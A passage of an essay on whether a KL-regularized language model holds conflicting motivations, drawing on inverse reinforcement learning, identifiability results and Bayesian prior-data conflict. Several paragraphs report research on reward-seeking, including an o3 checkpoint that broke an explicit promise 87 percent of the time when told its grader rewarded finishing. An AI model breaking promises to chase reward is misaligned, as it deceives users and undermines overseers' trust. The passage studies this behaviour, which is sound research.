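So the argument from a single objective fails, and inferring two motivations from two terms fails for the same reason.

### An objective of training, or a goal of the model?

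Both arguments also assume that a model trained on an objective acquires that objective as its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that this doesn't follow, because reward shapes the computations that produce a model's actions, and those computations need not be about reward.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led to the tidying, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot's decisions have never depended on thoughts about the button, the presses haven't strengthened such thoughts, and learning that the button exists gives the robot no reason to press it. This is true even though training selects for high reward, because training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects if the robot always earns reward by reaching the only red object in the room.

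Likewise, training with the penalty can keep a policy near the base without creating a goal in the model of staying near it. In the poem example, training might raise the frequency of the blunt reply from 10 to 34 percent by strengthening attention to bad rhymes, imitation of severe reviewers, or predictions about what raters like. Any of these could produce the same frequencies.

*The behavioral selection model* applies this kind of reasoning to the number of motivations. It considers a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Training could produce a model that seeks reward itself, or one with what the essay calls a kludge of several motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, weighted in a way that happens to yield the highest reward. The two models would behave identically in training, although the first has one motivation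 and the second has several. However, the essay defines a motivation by how well it predicts behaviour, without assuming that each one corresponds to a part of the network.

*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply to Turner, reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner restricts the original conclusion to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, which include the standard ones for language models, but admits to not having analysed the case where the policy starts as a pretrained language model. This gap is serious here because such a model has already been trained on text about reward and graders, so it may already contain computations about them that reward training could strengthen.

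There is now evidence that this happens. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, and compared how the copies behaved. They tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40 and 24 percent.

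So a model can come to track what its training rewards, and more training can strengthen this tendency. But the experiment bears only on the reward term. To find out whether a model also tracks the penalty, one would have to change what it believes about its base model's replies and see whether its own replies changed to match.

### What an unfinished run leaves

The analysis so far assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs stop short of it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) measures the shortfall as the score still to be gained, β·KL(π‖π*). If the poem run stops at the second row of the table, with the blunt reply at 20 percent, the policy is only 0.08 below the best score, but a net push of 0.61 toward bluntness remains for further training to act on.

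The imbalance can be much larger for rare replies. If the policy gives an abusive reply once in a million times and the optimum would give it once in a billion, the reply's residual at β = 1 is log 1,000, or about 6.9. But the reply adds less than 0.00001 to the shortfall, and the program would need about a million samples to come across it once. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a small model completing the words "This man is a". Standard methods quickly made offensive completions less likely and then made little further progress. A method that searched for low-reward completions made the offensive ones much less likely than the standard methods did, with almost the same average reward.

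A run can stop improving without reaching a balance between reward and penalty. Jia and colleagues note that practical algorithms rescale rewards and limit the size of updates, so they may not be heading for π*. If the program subtracts each prompt's average reward, a prompt whose sampled replies are all correct produces no push from reward, however far the policy is from the optimum. And if the network can't represent π*, training can stop while individual replies still have a net push, because the same parameters affect many replies and the pushes on them can cancel.

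An unfinished run usually leaves the model too close to its base. In an example from *The behavioral selection model*, a model never tries cheating strategies that would have earned more reward in training, so its behaviour stays closer to the pretrained model's. Lambert notes that with a strong penalty, training may also take more steps to reach a given distance from the base. A model's closeness to its base is therefore due partly to the penalty and partly to stopping early, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

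In the poem example, the policy in the second row is also the optimum for β = 2, to two decimal places. With β at 2, the penalty pushes twice as hard, which is just enough to cancel the push from reward. One developer could therefore finish a run at β = 2, another could interrupt a run at β = 1, and both would release models that flatter 44 percent of the time and are blunt 20 percent of the time. The pushes balance only in the finished run, but you couldn't tell from the models' answers which model came from it.

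## Can the optimum be split into base and reward in only one way?

In the poem example at β = 1, the optimal policy gives the flattering, mixed and blunt replies probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. We computed it from a base distribution that favoured flattery and a reward that favoured bluntness. Many other pairs of base and reward give the same policy, and in some of them the base and reward don't conflict.

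Some changes to the factors are trivial. The policy stays the same if one doubles both the rewards and β, or adds the same constant to every reward for a prompt. Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, these changes alter the numbers but not their order. Bluntness still gets a higher reward than flattery, and flattery is still more likely under the base model.

Replacing the base distribution is more serious. Take any distribution μ that gives every reply a positive probability, and let the new reward be β·log(π*(y)/μ(y)). The product of the new factors is

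μ(y)·exp(log(π*(y)/μ(y))) = π*(y).

A developer who used μ as the reference and trained on the new reward would therefore be training toward the same policy. Here are five ways to split the poem policy at β = 1, with the replies ordered flattering, mixed, blunt.

| Split | Reference | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.51, −0.20, −0.30 |
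| Reversed | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 1.58, 0.79, 0 |
| Agreeing | 0.30, 0.36, 0.34 | 0, 0.12, 0.08 |
| Constant reward | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0, 0, 0 |

The uniform split uses the single reward r + β·log π₀ from the previous section. A uniform reference gives every reply the same probability, so it contains no preference that could conflict with the reward. The reversed split does have a conflict, but in the opposite direction from the original, with a frank critic trained to flatter.

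The training objective doesn't favour any of the five either. As shown earlier, it equals a constant minus β·KL(π‖π*), and this holds for every split, so the five objectives differ only by constants. They rank unfinished policies in the same order, and exact training would push each reply equally hard under all of them. (Some practical algorithms rescale the reward before they apply the penalty, and those would treat the splits differently.)

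A uniform base is still a choice of base, because the rewards it implies depend on how one counts replies. Suppose the mixed reply comes in two equally likely wordings. The policy gives each of them about 0.19, which is less than flattery's 0.28. With a uniform reference over the four replies, the mixed wordings go from the highest reward to the lowest, and bluntness has the highest. The log-ratio to the original base doesn't change, because each wording has half the mixed reply's probability under both the policy and the original base.

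### Why direct preference optimization needs two models

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of training directly on pairs of replies, works only because its users fix one split in advance. It assumes that a rater prefers reply a to reply b with probability

1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

With the poem's rewards, the formula predicts that raters choose the blunt reply over the flattering one 88 percent of the time. DPO puts the model's own log-ratio in place of the reward, then adjusts the model until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. This procedure has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference model inside the log-ratio imposes the constraint implicitly.

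Rafailov and colleagues group together all rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, since these predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. They prove that every group contains exactly one reward of the form β·log(π/π₀), provided that β is fixed and the reference π₀ gives every reply a positive probability. The substitution therefore doesn't limit which choices or optimal policies can be represented. However, the reward is unique only once someone has chosen the reference and β.

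In the poem example, the finished model's log-probabilities for the blunt and flattering replies differ by 0.21. Subtracting the base model's log-probabilities gives the correct reward gap of 2. Someone who had lost the base model and assumed a uniform reference would infer a reward gap of 0.21 and predict that raters choose bluntness 55 percent of the time. With the reversed reference, the gap would be −1.58 and the prediction would be 17 percent. Asking the raters would show which prediction was right, but it wouldn't show that the model likes what the raters liked.

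Researchers read different rewards off language models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) takes the log-ratio of a tuned model's probability to its reference model's for each token, and treats the sum as an implicit reward. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which studies models that improve by judging their own replies, the reward is the log-probability that a single model gives a reply. For the finished poem model, the log-ratio ranks bluntness first and the log-probability ranks the mixed reply first. Neither is mistaken, because the log-ratio measures what training changed and the log-probability measures what the model now tends to write.

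*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) concludes that when a model acts in an unpredictable environment, even having both the base and fine-tuned policies isn't enough to recover the exact reward. When a model only writes text, each token leads to exactly one new prefix, so the values V of the intermediate prefixes cancel when one adds up the log-ratios. When it sends a query to a search engine, what comes next depends partly on the results. The log-ratio for the query reflects the average value of the results that might have come back, while the log-ratios for later steps start from the value of the results that did, so these values don't cancel.

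### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward from what it does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus λ times the entropy of their policy. This amounts to fixing a uniform reference and a coefficient at the outset. They also assume that an observer knows the policy perfectly. Even so, the reward is not determined. One can assign any value v(s) to each state s, and there is then exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal and gives the states those values:

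f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)].

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and γ is a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Counting the unknowns explains the result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The n missing numbers are the values v.

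If a model chooses whole replies in a single step, this freedom shrinks to the harmless constant for each prompt. It matters more when the model chooses token by token. Developers could give the poem model 2 points for opening with "Frankly" and nothing for what follows, or nothing for the opening and 2 points for the criticism. The totals are equal, so the optimal policies are too, and the model's behaviour can't show whether it says "Frankly" for its own sake or only as a step toward the criticism. As Kang (2026) describes the problem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much comes from what it leads to.

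Economists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. Kang explains that they usually assume they know the reward of one action in each state, which gives the remaining rewards unique values. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacing the engine, and the economist specifies its cost instead of estimating it. Kang calls this assumption a normalization, and it selects one of the candidate rewards by convention.

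Kang also proves that two accounts of an agent's randomness fit the same choices. On the first, the agent gets a bonus for entropy, so varied behaviour is part of what it maximizes. On the second, the agent always takes the option it likes best at that moment, but an unobserved random shock changes how much it likes each option. With shocks from a suitable distribution, the rewards in the uniform split give probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 on both accounts. On the second account, the agent flatters 28 percent of the time because flattery is the option it likes best at those moments.

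*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to very general sets of states and actions. It adds that behaviour puts no limit on rewards for things the policy never does. In the earlier example, the base never writes the parody, so nobody could learn from the optimal policy that the parody had a reward of 1,000. The paper also defines entropy relative to a reference measure that the analyst picks, so even a description with one reward and an entropy bonus includes a choice of reference.

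### Planners, rewards and simplicity

These results all assume that the agent is optimal for some objective of a known form. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. Its first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is.

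Preferring simple explanations does not exclude such a contrived planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward. A program that generates the policy needs only a few more symbols to add a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero. It needs about as few to add a planner that maximizes immediate reward and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. So in any reasonable programming language, these degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit the policy. Reversing the sign of a reward, and of the planner's response to it, also barely lengthens the program, so an agent that hates candour and pursues what it hates is about as simple as one that loves candour and pursues what it loves.

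Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how large they are. This part is a conjecture with supporting arguments. The reasonable pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, since they have to generate the policy first. But even then, the reasonable pair would differ in length by only a few symbols from the same pair with its signs reversed. They conclude that one needs assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or as approximately rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation can't supply them.

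Their theorems concern policies that always take the same action in a given state, but the same constructions work for policies that choose actions with some probability. Simplicity does help with reward-trained models. If the reward is just whether an answer passes a check, describing the optimum by its base model and checker is far shorter than listing the probability of every reply, so it is reasonable to conclude that the base and the checker are the right components.

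Simplicity doesn't determine the role of each ingredient. In one description, a planner multiplies the base probabilities π₀ by exp(R/β), where the reward R is the checker's score, so the base model is part of how the planner acts. In another, the planner gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the checker's score plus β·log π₀, so the base model is part of its goal. Both descriptions contain the same base model and checker, and their lengths are nearly equal.

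### The argument that there is no fact

This suggests an argument that the finished model has no definite number of motivations. The optimal policy determines how often the model gives each reply. Just as 12 is both 3 times 4 and 2 times 6, the same policy can be written as the product of two factors that conflict, two factors that agree, or a reward and a reference that favours no reply over another. If nothing else about the model favours one of these splits, then there is no fact about whether it is torn between flattery and candour.

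The same argument counts against saying that the model has exactly one motivation. The uniform split is one of five in the table, and we have no more reason to call it the true one than any of the others. So if the argument succeeds, it supports the view that the number of motivations depends on how one describes the model.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in decision theory. Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as assigning a probability to each possible event and maximizing expected utility. *Representation theorems and realism about degrees of belief* (2000) points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. So a person can be described as having probabilities without necessarily having them. Meacham and Weisberg also deny that the theorems establish what degrees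 of belief and utilities are. By the same reasoning, a model whose policy can be written as two opposed factors need not have two opposed motivations.

A realist thinks there is a fact about which mental states an agent has, but need not think that every number in a representation describes those states. *Realism and representations in decision theory* distinguishes numerical, scalar and structural kinds of realism to clarify what a realist is committed to. A realist about motivations can treat the zero and the unit of reward as conventions. The choice of reference is much harder to treat as a convention, because moving from the original split to the reversed one changes which reply each factor favours.

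Still, several descriptions can fit the same evidence even when only one of them is true. A complete record of every event in the universe would fit many combinations of laws and initial conditions, including one with a single law stating that exactly those events happen. Few people conclude from this that there is no fact about the laws of nature. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing else about the model favours one split, and at least three things might.

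### Training history

The developers started with a particular base model, collected particular ratings and chose a value of β, so they know that the original split, not the reversed one, describes what happened.

This shows that two ingredients went into the policy, but it is a poor guide to how many are there now, because different histories can lead to the same policy. Suppose the developers train the poem model in two rounds, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 in each, and use the result of the first round as the reference for the second. They get the same three probabilities as before, but from three ingredients. Ten rounds with smaller rewards would have involved eleven ingredients, and nobody would say that the model has eleven motivations.

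Or suppose that another laboratory trains a fresh network to imitate the finished model's replies perfectly. The copy flatters and criticizes exactly as often as the original, though it was trained on a single target with no reward. Someone who counts motivations by counting training ingredients must say that the original has two and the copy has one, even if both networks work the same way inside. A state's history may help determine what the state is about, but this matters only once there is reason to think the state exists.

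### Internal mechanism

The log of the optimum is log π₀ plus r/β, minus a constant. If engineers found one group of components in the poem model whose output matches log π₀, another whose output matches r/β, and a later layer that adds them, they would have a strong reason to prefer the original split. Switching off the first group would leave a model that chose replies by reward alone, and switching off the second would restore the base model. The reversed split would lack this support because nothing in the network would correspond to its reward.

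A finding like this would establish that the network has two parts, but a network without them could give the same replies. Only experiments on trained networks can show which kind training produces.

Even a complete account of the mechanism may not settle the matter. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong a similar question about people, whether a perfect model of a human brain would help to identify that person's preferences. Byrnes guessed that we would also need a function that takes the model and gives the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. That seems right, but the model would leave much less to decide than behaviour alone would. If changing the part that stores the reward changes what the agent does, we can already rule out a planner that ignores its reward. We would still have to decide which parts should be called motivations.

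### Behaviour under intervention

Cao and colleagues also prove that the reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing an agent with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. This works because rewards that predict the same behaviour in one setting usually predict different behaviour in another.

The splits of the poem policy also give different results when β changes. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 while the reference and the reward stay the same, the probability of the blunt reply rises to 0.66 under the original split, stays at about 0.35 under the uniform split and drops to 0.14 under the reversed one. But to run this experiment, developers would have to train again from the base model, and the result would only confirm which reference and reward they had used. Someone who has both models can calculate the new optimum without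 training, by squaring the finished model's probabilities, dividing by the base model's and rescaling, but the base probabilities still come from outside the finished model.

Changing how the finished model is sampled is easier but less informative. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies and rescaling them, which makes likely replies likelier, gives 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35. The uniform split predicts the same numbers for β = 0.5, but the match is not evidence for that split, because squaring gives this result whatever base and reward produced the original probabilities.

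A better experiment would change something inside the model that affects only one of the supposed factors. Højmark and colleagues came close to this for reward in the o3 experiment described earlier, where they changed the model's beliefs about its grader. For the poem model, one could combine such a change with another that affects only its expectations about how reviews usually read. If each change shifted the log-odds of bluntness by the same amount whether or not the other was present, the model's behaviour would have two separately adjustable sources.

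This would be qualified evidence that two things are there. The theorem of Cao and colleagues applies to an agent that keeps its reward and finds the best policy for each new environment. A trained network may instead repeat old responses in a new setting where they are no longer rewarded, and its behaviour there would then be better evidence of how its training generalized than of its motivations. Even if two sources of behaviour can be adjusted separately, they may not both be motivations. A man who carries an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and expects rain will leave it at home if he loses either the desire or the expectation, but only the desire is a motivation.

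## Can a prior and a likelihood conflict inside a posterior?

The umbrella example suggests that the base distribution might be closer to an expectation than to a desire. The product form fits this idea, because people who use Bayes' rule to revise an expectation in light of new evidence also multiply and rescale. Suppose a scholar gives an unsigned poem a 0.8 probability of being by Anne and a 0.2 probability of being by Ben. She then notices a rare word that occurs in 5 percent of Anne's poems and 50 percent of Ben's. She multiplies each starting probability (the prior) by the probability of finding the word if that poet wrote the poem (the likelihood), which gives 0.04 for Anne and 0.10 for Ben. Dividing by their sum, 0.14, gives the posterior, 0.29 for Anne and 0.71 for Ben. The sum is the probability she would have given, before reading the poem, to finding the word in it.

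Her prior favoured Anne and the word favours Ben, but nobody would say she has two conflicting motivations. If the reward-tilted optimum is a posterior in the same sense, the pull between the base model and the reward may be only a disagreement between two pieces of information.

### Reading the optimum as a posterior

Korbak and colleagues defend this reading. They treat the base distribution as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, which means searching for the distribution closest to a posterior among those a network can represent. The mathematics is not in dispute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence again and notes that the proof is essentially the one that justifies variational inference in general.

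For exp(r/β) to be a real likelihood, there must be some event whose probability depends on the reply. We can construct one by first subtracting the highest reward from every reward, which leaves π* unchanged. In the poem example at β = 1, the multipliers become 0.14 for flattery, 0.37 for the mixed reply and 1 for bluntness. If an editor reads replies from the base model and accepts each kind with that probability, the event is acceptance, and π* is the distribution of the base model's replies given that the editor accepted them.

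For some rewards, exp(r/β) is a real acceptance probability. If r is the logarithm of the probability that readers find a reply inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is the base model's distribution conditioned on readers finding the reply inoffensive. For most rewards, nobody accepts replies at rates given by exp(r/β), and taking the exponential is a modelling choice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* more cautiously calls π* a Gibbs posterior and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. A Gibbs posterior is a prior multiplied by the exponential of some score and rescaled, and the score need not come from any theory of how the data arose.

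In Bayesian terms, the coefficient β also sets how many times the evidence is counted. At β = 0.5 each multiplier is the square of its value at β = 1, as if the same evidence had been counted twice. At β = 0.02 it is as if the evidence had been counted fifty times, and a scholar who counted one rare word that many times would be far too confident that Ben wrote the poem.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian description explains why KL-regularized training works. Maximizing reward alone leads to collapse, whereas generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution without maximizing a reward, gives results comparable to KL-regularized training. They infer that KL-regularized training succeeds because it matches a distribution. This is a good reason to think of π* as a target, but a good target need not be anyone's posterior.

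When the argument appeared online, some readers objected that the best action is not random. They thought a model should give the reply that looks best given its beliefs, and that developers who want variety should reward it. Defenders answered that reward models are imperfect, so nobody should trust one without a prior, and that human text may already contain much of what people value. One defender traced the disagreement to what people want a language model to be. Closeness to the base model may matter only as a means if they want a decision-maker that acts in the world, but it may be valuable in itself if they want a model of text, or something like a store of human knowledge that they can talk to.

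That dispute is about what developers should build, so it doesn't settle how many motivations a finished model has. But the objection about randomness points to a weakness in the analogy. The scholar's 0.29 and 0.71 measure her confidence about something that has already happened. Asked to name the author, she would say Ben every time, not 71 percent of the time. The poem model, however, actually gives the mixed reply 38 percent of the time, and this figure need not be its confidence in anything.

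### How statisticians find a conflict

Statisticians have their own concept of conflict between a prior and a likelihood. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) defines it as the case where the prior puts most of its probability on parameter values for which the observed data would be surprising.

Suppose someone expects a quantity θ to be near 0, with a normal distribution of variance 1. An instrument whose errors also have variance 1 then gives a reading of 10. Leaving out constants, the prior times the likelihood is

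exp(−θ²/2)·exp(−(10 − θ)²/2) = exp(−25)·exp(−(θ − 5)²).

The last factor is a normal curve centred at 5 with variance 0.5. The factor exp(−25) is the same for every θ, so rescaling removes it. If the instrument had read 0, the product would have been exp(−θ²), a normal curve centred at 0 with the same variance. The posterior is therefore just as narrow when the two sources are far apart as when they agree. Gelman (2025), in *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model*, uses this example and remarks that the result appears with "no red flags".

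This posterior gives an 84 percent probability to values between 4 and 6, though the prior gave that range only about 3 chances in 100,000. Walter and Coolen (2016) say in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* that such averaging creates a false sense of certainty. A prior centred at 5 and a reading of 5 would have produced the same posterior, so someone who saw only the posterior could not tell whether the prior and the reading had agreed.

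The sign of conflict is in the factor that disappeared. Under the prior, a reading of 10 is exp(25), or about 70 billion, times less likely than a reading of 0. Evans and Moshonov's test uses the same information. Averaging over the prior gives a predictive distribution for the reading, centred at 0 with a variance of 2, because uncertainty about θ and the instrument's error each contribute 1. The test computes the probability, under this distribution, of a reading at least as improbable as the actual one. This probability is 0.48 for a reading of 1 and about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² for a reading of 10.

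In another of their examples, the prior expects a success rate of about 0.2. One success in ten trials gives a result of 0.74, which shows no sign of conflict. Nine successes give about 0.0001, which does indicate conflict. The posterior mean success rate is then 0.40, far from both the prior's 0.2 and the observed 0.9.

Gelman adds that data can conflict with a prior only through a model of how the data arose. If the instrument's errors had a variance of 100, a reading of 10 would be unremarkable. His own example is a striking rise in Mississippi's reading scores after a change in education policy. The scores look convincing if they measure children's reading without bias. Earlier apparent successes in education that turned out to be artefacts are a reason for doubt, but only if this policy resembles the earlier ones. Rejecting either assumption may remove the conflict.

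### When one source gives way

The compromise at 5 results from the shape of the normal curve. Gagnon (2023) explains in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* that the curve's tails thin so quickly that each source gives extremely low probability to the values most probable under the other. Values in between are improbable under both sources, but the product of the two densities is larger there than at either end.

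A Student distribution looks much like a normal one near its centre but has heavier tails, so it gives distant values more probability. If the prior in the example is a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom (a number that sets how heavy the tails are), the posterior peaks at about 9.5 and has a variance close to 1. The reading alone would give almost the same result, so the prior has little influence. If instead the prior is normal and the instrument's errors follow the Student distribution, the posterior peaks at about 0.5.

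The prior and the likelihood can both have heavy tails. McElreath (2023), in *Demonstration of how normal and student-t distributions interact in Bayesian updating*, provides code for several combinations of the two distributions. When the prior and the likelihood are both Student-t with two degrees of freedom and their centres are ten units apart, the posterior has two peaks, one close to each centre. Halfway between the peaks, the posterior density is about a seventh of its peak value.

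The prior and the likelihood are equally far apart in all these examples, yet the posterior may be a narrow compromise, a near copy of one of them, or a curve with two peaks. Only the two peaks might make an observer suspect a conflict, and they don't prove one, because a prior with two peaks and uninformative data would give a similar curve. Conflict is a relation between the prior and the likelihood, so the posterior alone may not show it.

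The same is true of policies. Suppose the base model rarely wrote mixed reviews, and gave flattery a probability of 0.89, the mixed reply 0.01 and bluntness 0.10. With the usual rewards and β = 1, the optimum would be flattering 54 percent of the time, blunt 45 percent and mixed less than 2 percent. This model looks far more divided than the original, which gives the mixed reply most often. But bluntness still has the highest reward, and flattery is still the base model's most likely reply.

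Conflict also affects how much the choice of prior matters. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, show that certain Bayesian conclusions are robust to changes in the prior when it fits the data, but may not be when the two conflict. In the instrument example, replacing the normal prior with the Student one moves the posterior's peak from 5 to 9.5 when the reading is 10, but doesn't move it when the reading is 0.

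Walter and Coolen use this sensitivity by calculating with a set of priors instead of one. Suppose that every prior in the set expects a success rate of 0.2, but their strengths range from the equivalent of 5 earlier trials to 25. After two successes in ten trials, every estimate is 0.20. After nine successes, the estimates range from 0.40 to 0.67, and this wide range shows the disagreement between prior and data that a single posterior would hide.

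### Z as a sign of disagreement

For the tilted policy, the normalizer Z corresponds to the scholar's 0.14. Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base model, so it is close to the largest multiplier when the base model already gives high probability to the best-rewarded replies, and well below it otherwise. The table's middle column shows the poem example at β = 1. The last column reverses the rewards, so that flattery, which is more probable under the base model, also earns the higher reward.

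| | Rewards favour bluntness | Rewards favour flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizer Z | 2.15 | 5.35 |
| Largest exp(r/β) | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| Z divided by the largest multiplier | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| KL divergence of π* from the base | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The ratio in the third row is the share of the base model's replies that the imaginary editor accepts. It is below 1 even when the base and the reward agree, because the base still writes some replies that earn less than the maximum reward. A base model with no preference among the three replies would have a ratio of 0.50, so a ratio of 0.29 indicates disagreement and 0.72 indicates agreement.

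The disagreement in the poem example is mild. With the editor's acceptance as the data, Evans and Moshonov's test gives 0.29, which few statisticians would find alarming. Real training can involve much greater disagreement. When a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is very small, the ratio is close to the base model's accuracy, so it is about 0.001 for a problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* predicts that such poor overlap makes training unstable. It explains the common practice of starting with brief supervised training as a way to move the base toward high-reward replies. In Bayesian terms, developers replace the prior because it fits the evidence badly.

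The ratio also depends on how one turns ratings into a likelihood, as Gelman's remark about models suggests. With the same base and rewards, the ratio is 0.86 at β = 10 and 0.10 at β = 0.1, because a smaller β treats the raters' preferences as stronger evidence.

Another possible sign of conflict is how far the posterior has moved from the prior. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) bases a test on this. In the instrument example, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 12.6 when the reading is 10 and 0.10 when it is 0. For the poem, the figures are 0.30 and 0.13. But a large movement does not always mean disagreement. If the rewards favour flattery and β is 0.1, the optimum flatters almost every time and its divergence from the base model is 0.51, even though the base model and the reward rank the replies in the same order. In statistics,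 one can allow for this by comparing the movement with what would be expected under the prior. A base model assigns probabilities to replies but not to possible reward functions, so it gives no expected movement to compare against.

The poem model also shows the sensitivity that Al-Labadi and Evans describe. Suppose the base model gives bluntness a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.10, and flattery 0.65 instead of 0.60. When the rewards favour bluntness, this change lowers its frequency in the optimum from 34 to 20 percent. When they favour flattery, the change raises the frequency of flattery only from 83 to 85 percent.

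All these measures require the base model or the reward as well as the optimum. The ratio of Z to the largest multiplier equals the smallest value of π₀(y)/π*(y) over all replies, so it depends on the choice of π₀. For the five earlier splits of the poem policy, the ratio is 0.29 for the original, 0.88 for the uniform split, 0.36 for the reversed split, 0.95 for the agreeing split and 1 for the split with constant reward.

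### Is a reward evidence?

In the instrument example, the prior and the reading concern the same quantity, which has one true value. If they are far apart, Gelman says, something is wrong with the prior model, the data model or both. A gap between the base model and the reward doesn't have to involve a mistake. The base model's 0.6 for flattery may be an accurate estimate of how often people flatter a poet who asks for an opinion. Raters who prefer candour want the model to reply differently from most people, but they don't dispute that estimate.

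More data also affect Bayesian inference and fine-tuning differently. Evans and Moshonov point out that a conflict matters less as data accumulate, because the prior's influence shrinks toward zero. More ratings make the reward estimate more accurate, but the base's influence on the optimum shrinks only if developers lower β or increase the scale of the rewards. So β controls the base's influence as the quantity of evidence controls the prior's in statistics, though the value of β may have nothing to do with how much evidence there is.

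The analogy works best for verifiable rewards. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and the base model gives probability 0.6 to 398 and 0.3 to the correct answer, 408. A checker accepts only 408. If the base probabilities express confidence about which answer is right, they concern the same fact as the checker's result, so the disagreement is evidential and training corrects a mistaken opinion. But the base probabilities may instead reflect how often each answer follows such a question in written text, including errors. In that case 0.6 may be an accurate estimate, and the checker's result doesn't contradict it. Which description is right depends on whether the base distribution is a belief at all and, if so, what it is about.

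At the other extreme, suppose a stationery company trains a model to mention its pens whenever someone asks about a poem. The optimum has the same form, and one can still imagine an editor who accepts replies at the right rates. But the reward is at most evidence of what the company wants, not evidence that the pens are good or that poets want to hear about them. One can always define an event whose probability is proportional to exp(r/β), just as one can always find a reward that fits a given policy, so being able to define one doesn't show that the reward is evidence about pens or poets.

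Ratings of poetry criticism lie between these extremes. A rater may prefer the blunt reply because she thinks its criticisms are correct, or because she enjoys harshness. The reward model learns only from her choice, so both reasons can lead to the same r, Z and π*. We therefore can't determine from the formula whether the disagreement is evidential.

A better guide is how behaviour changes when the source of the evidence turns out to be unreliable. Someone who learns that a gauge is broken stops relying on its reading. If the poem model favours bluntness because training gave it the belief that frank criticism helps poets, convincing it that the raters were wrong should weaken the tendency, whereas the same information may change nothing if the model has simply come to favour bluntness. Bernard Williams drew a related contrast between conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. In the o3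 experiment described earlier, a late checkpoint relied on a belief about what earns reward, but such a belief affects behaviour only in an agent already disposed to act on it.

Even where the Bayesian reading fits best, a posterior alone doesn't explain what someone says. The scholar names Ben because she also wants to give the right answer, and with a different aim she might use the same posterior to mislead a rival. Likewise, if the base model and the reward both provide information about which reply is suitable, something must still dispose the model to give suitable replies. On this account the model has one motivation and two sources of information, which is a version of the third candidate answer.

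Even if the reward is not evidence, the disagreement need not be motivational. The raters preferred candour, and the people who wrote the training text often flattered, but this is a difference between two groups of people. It is a motivational conflict only if the model itself has both preferences as motivations. The product form is not evidence that it does, because the scholar's posterior has the same form and neither of its factors is a desire.

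## Is the base distribution a motivation, a habit, a belief or a cost?

The base distribution seems to meet the minimal definition of a motivation easily. At β = 1 the poem model still flatters 28 percent of the time, partly because it has kept some of the base's leaning toward flattery. But what remains of the base distribution might be more like an accent, which disposes a person to pronounce vowels in a certain way and helps explain how they sound, though few people would call it a motivation.

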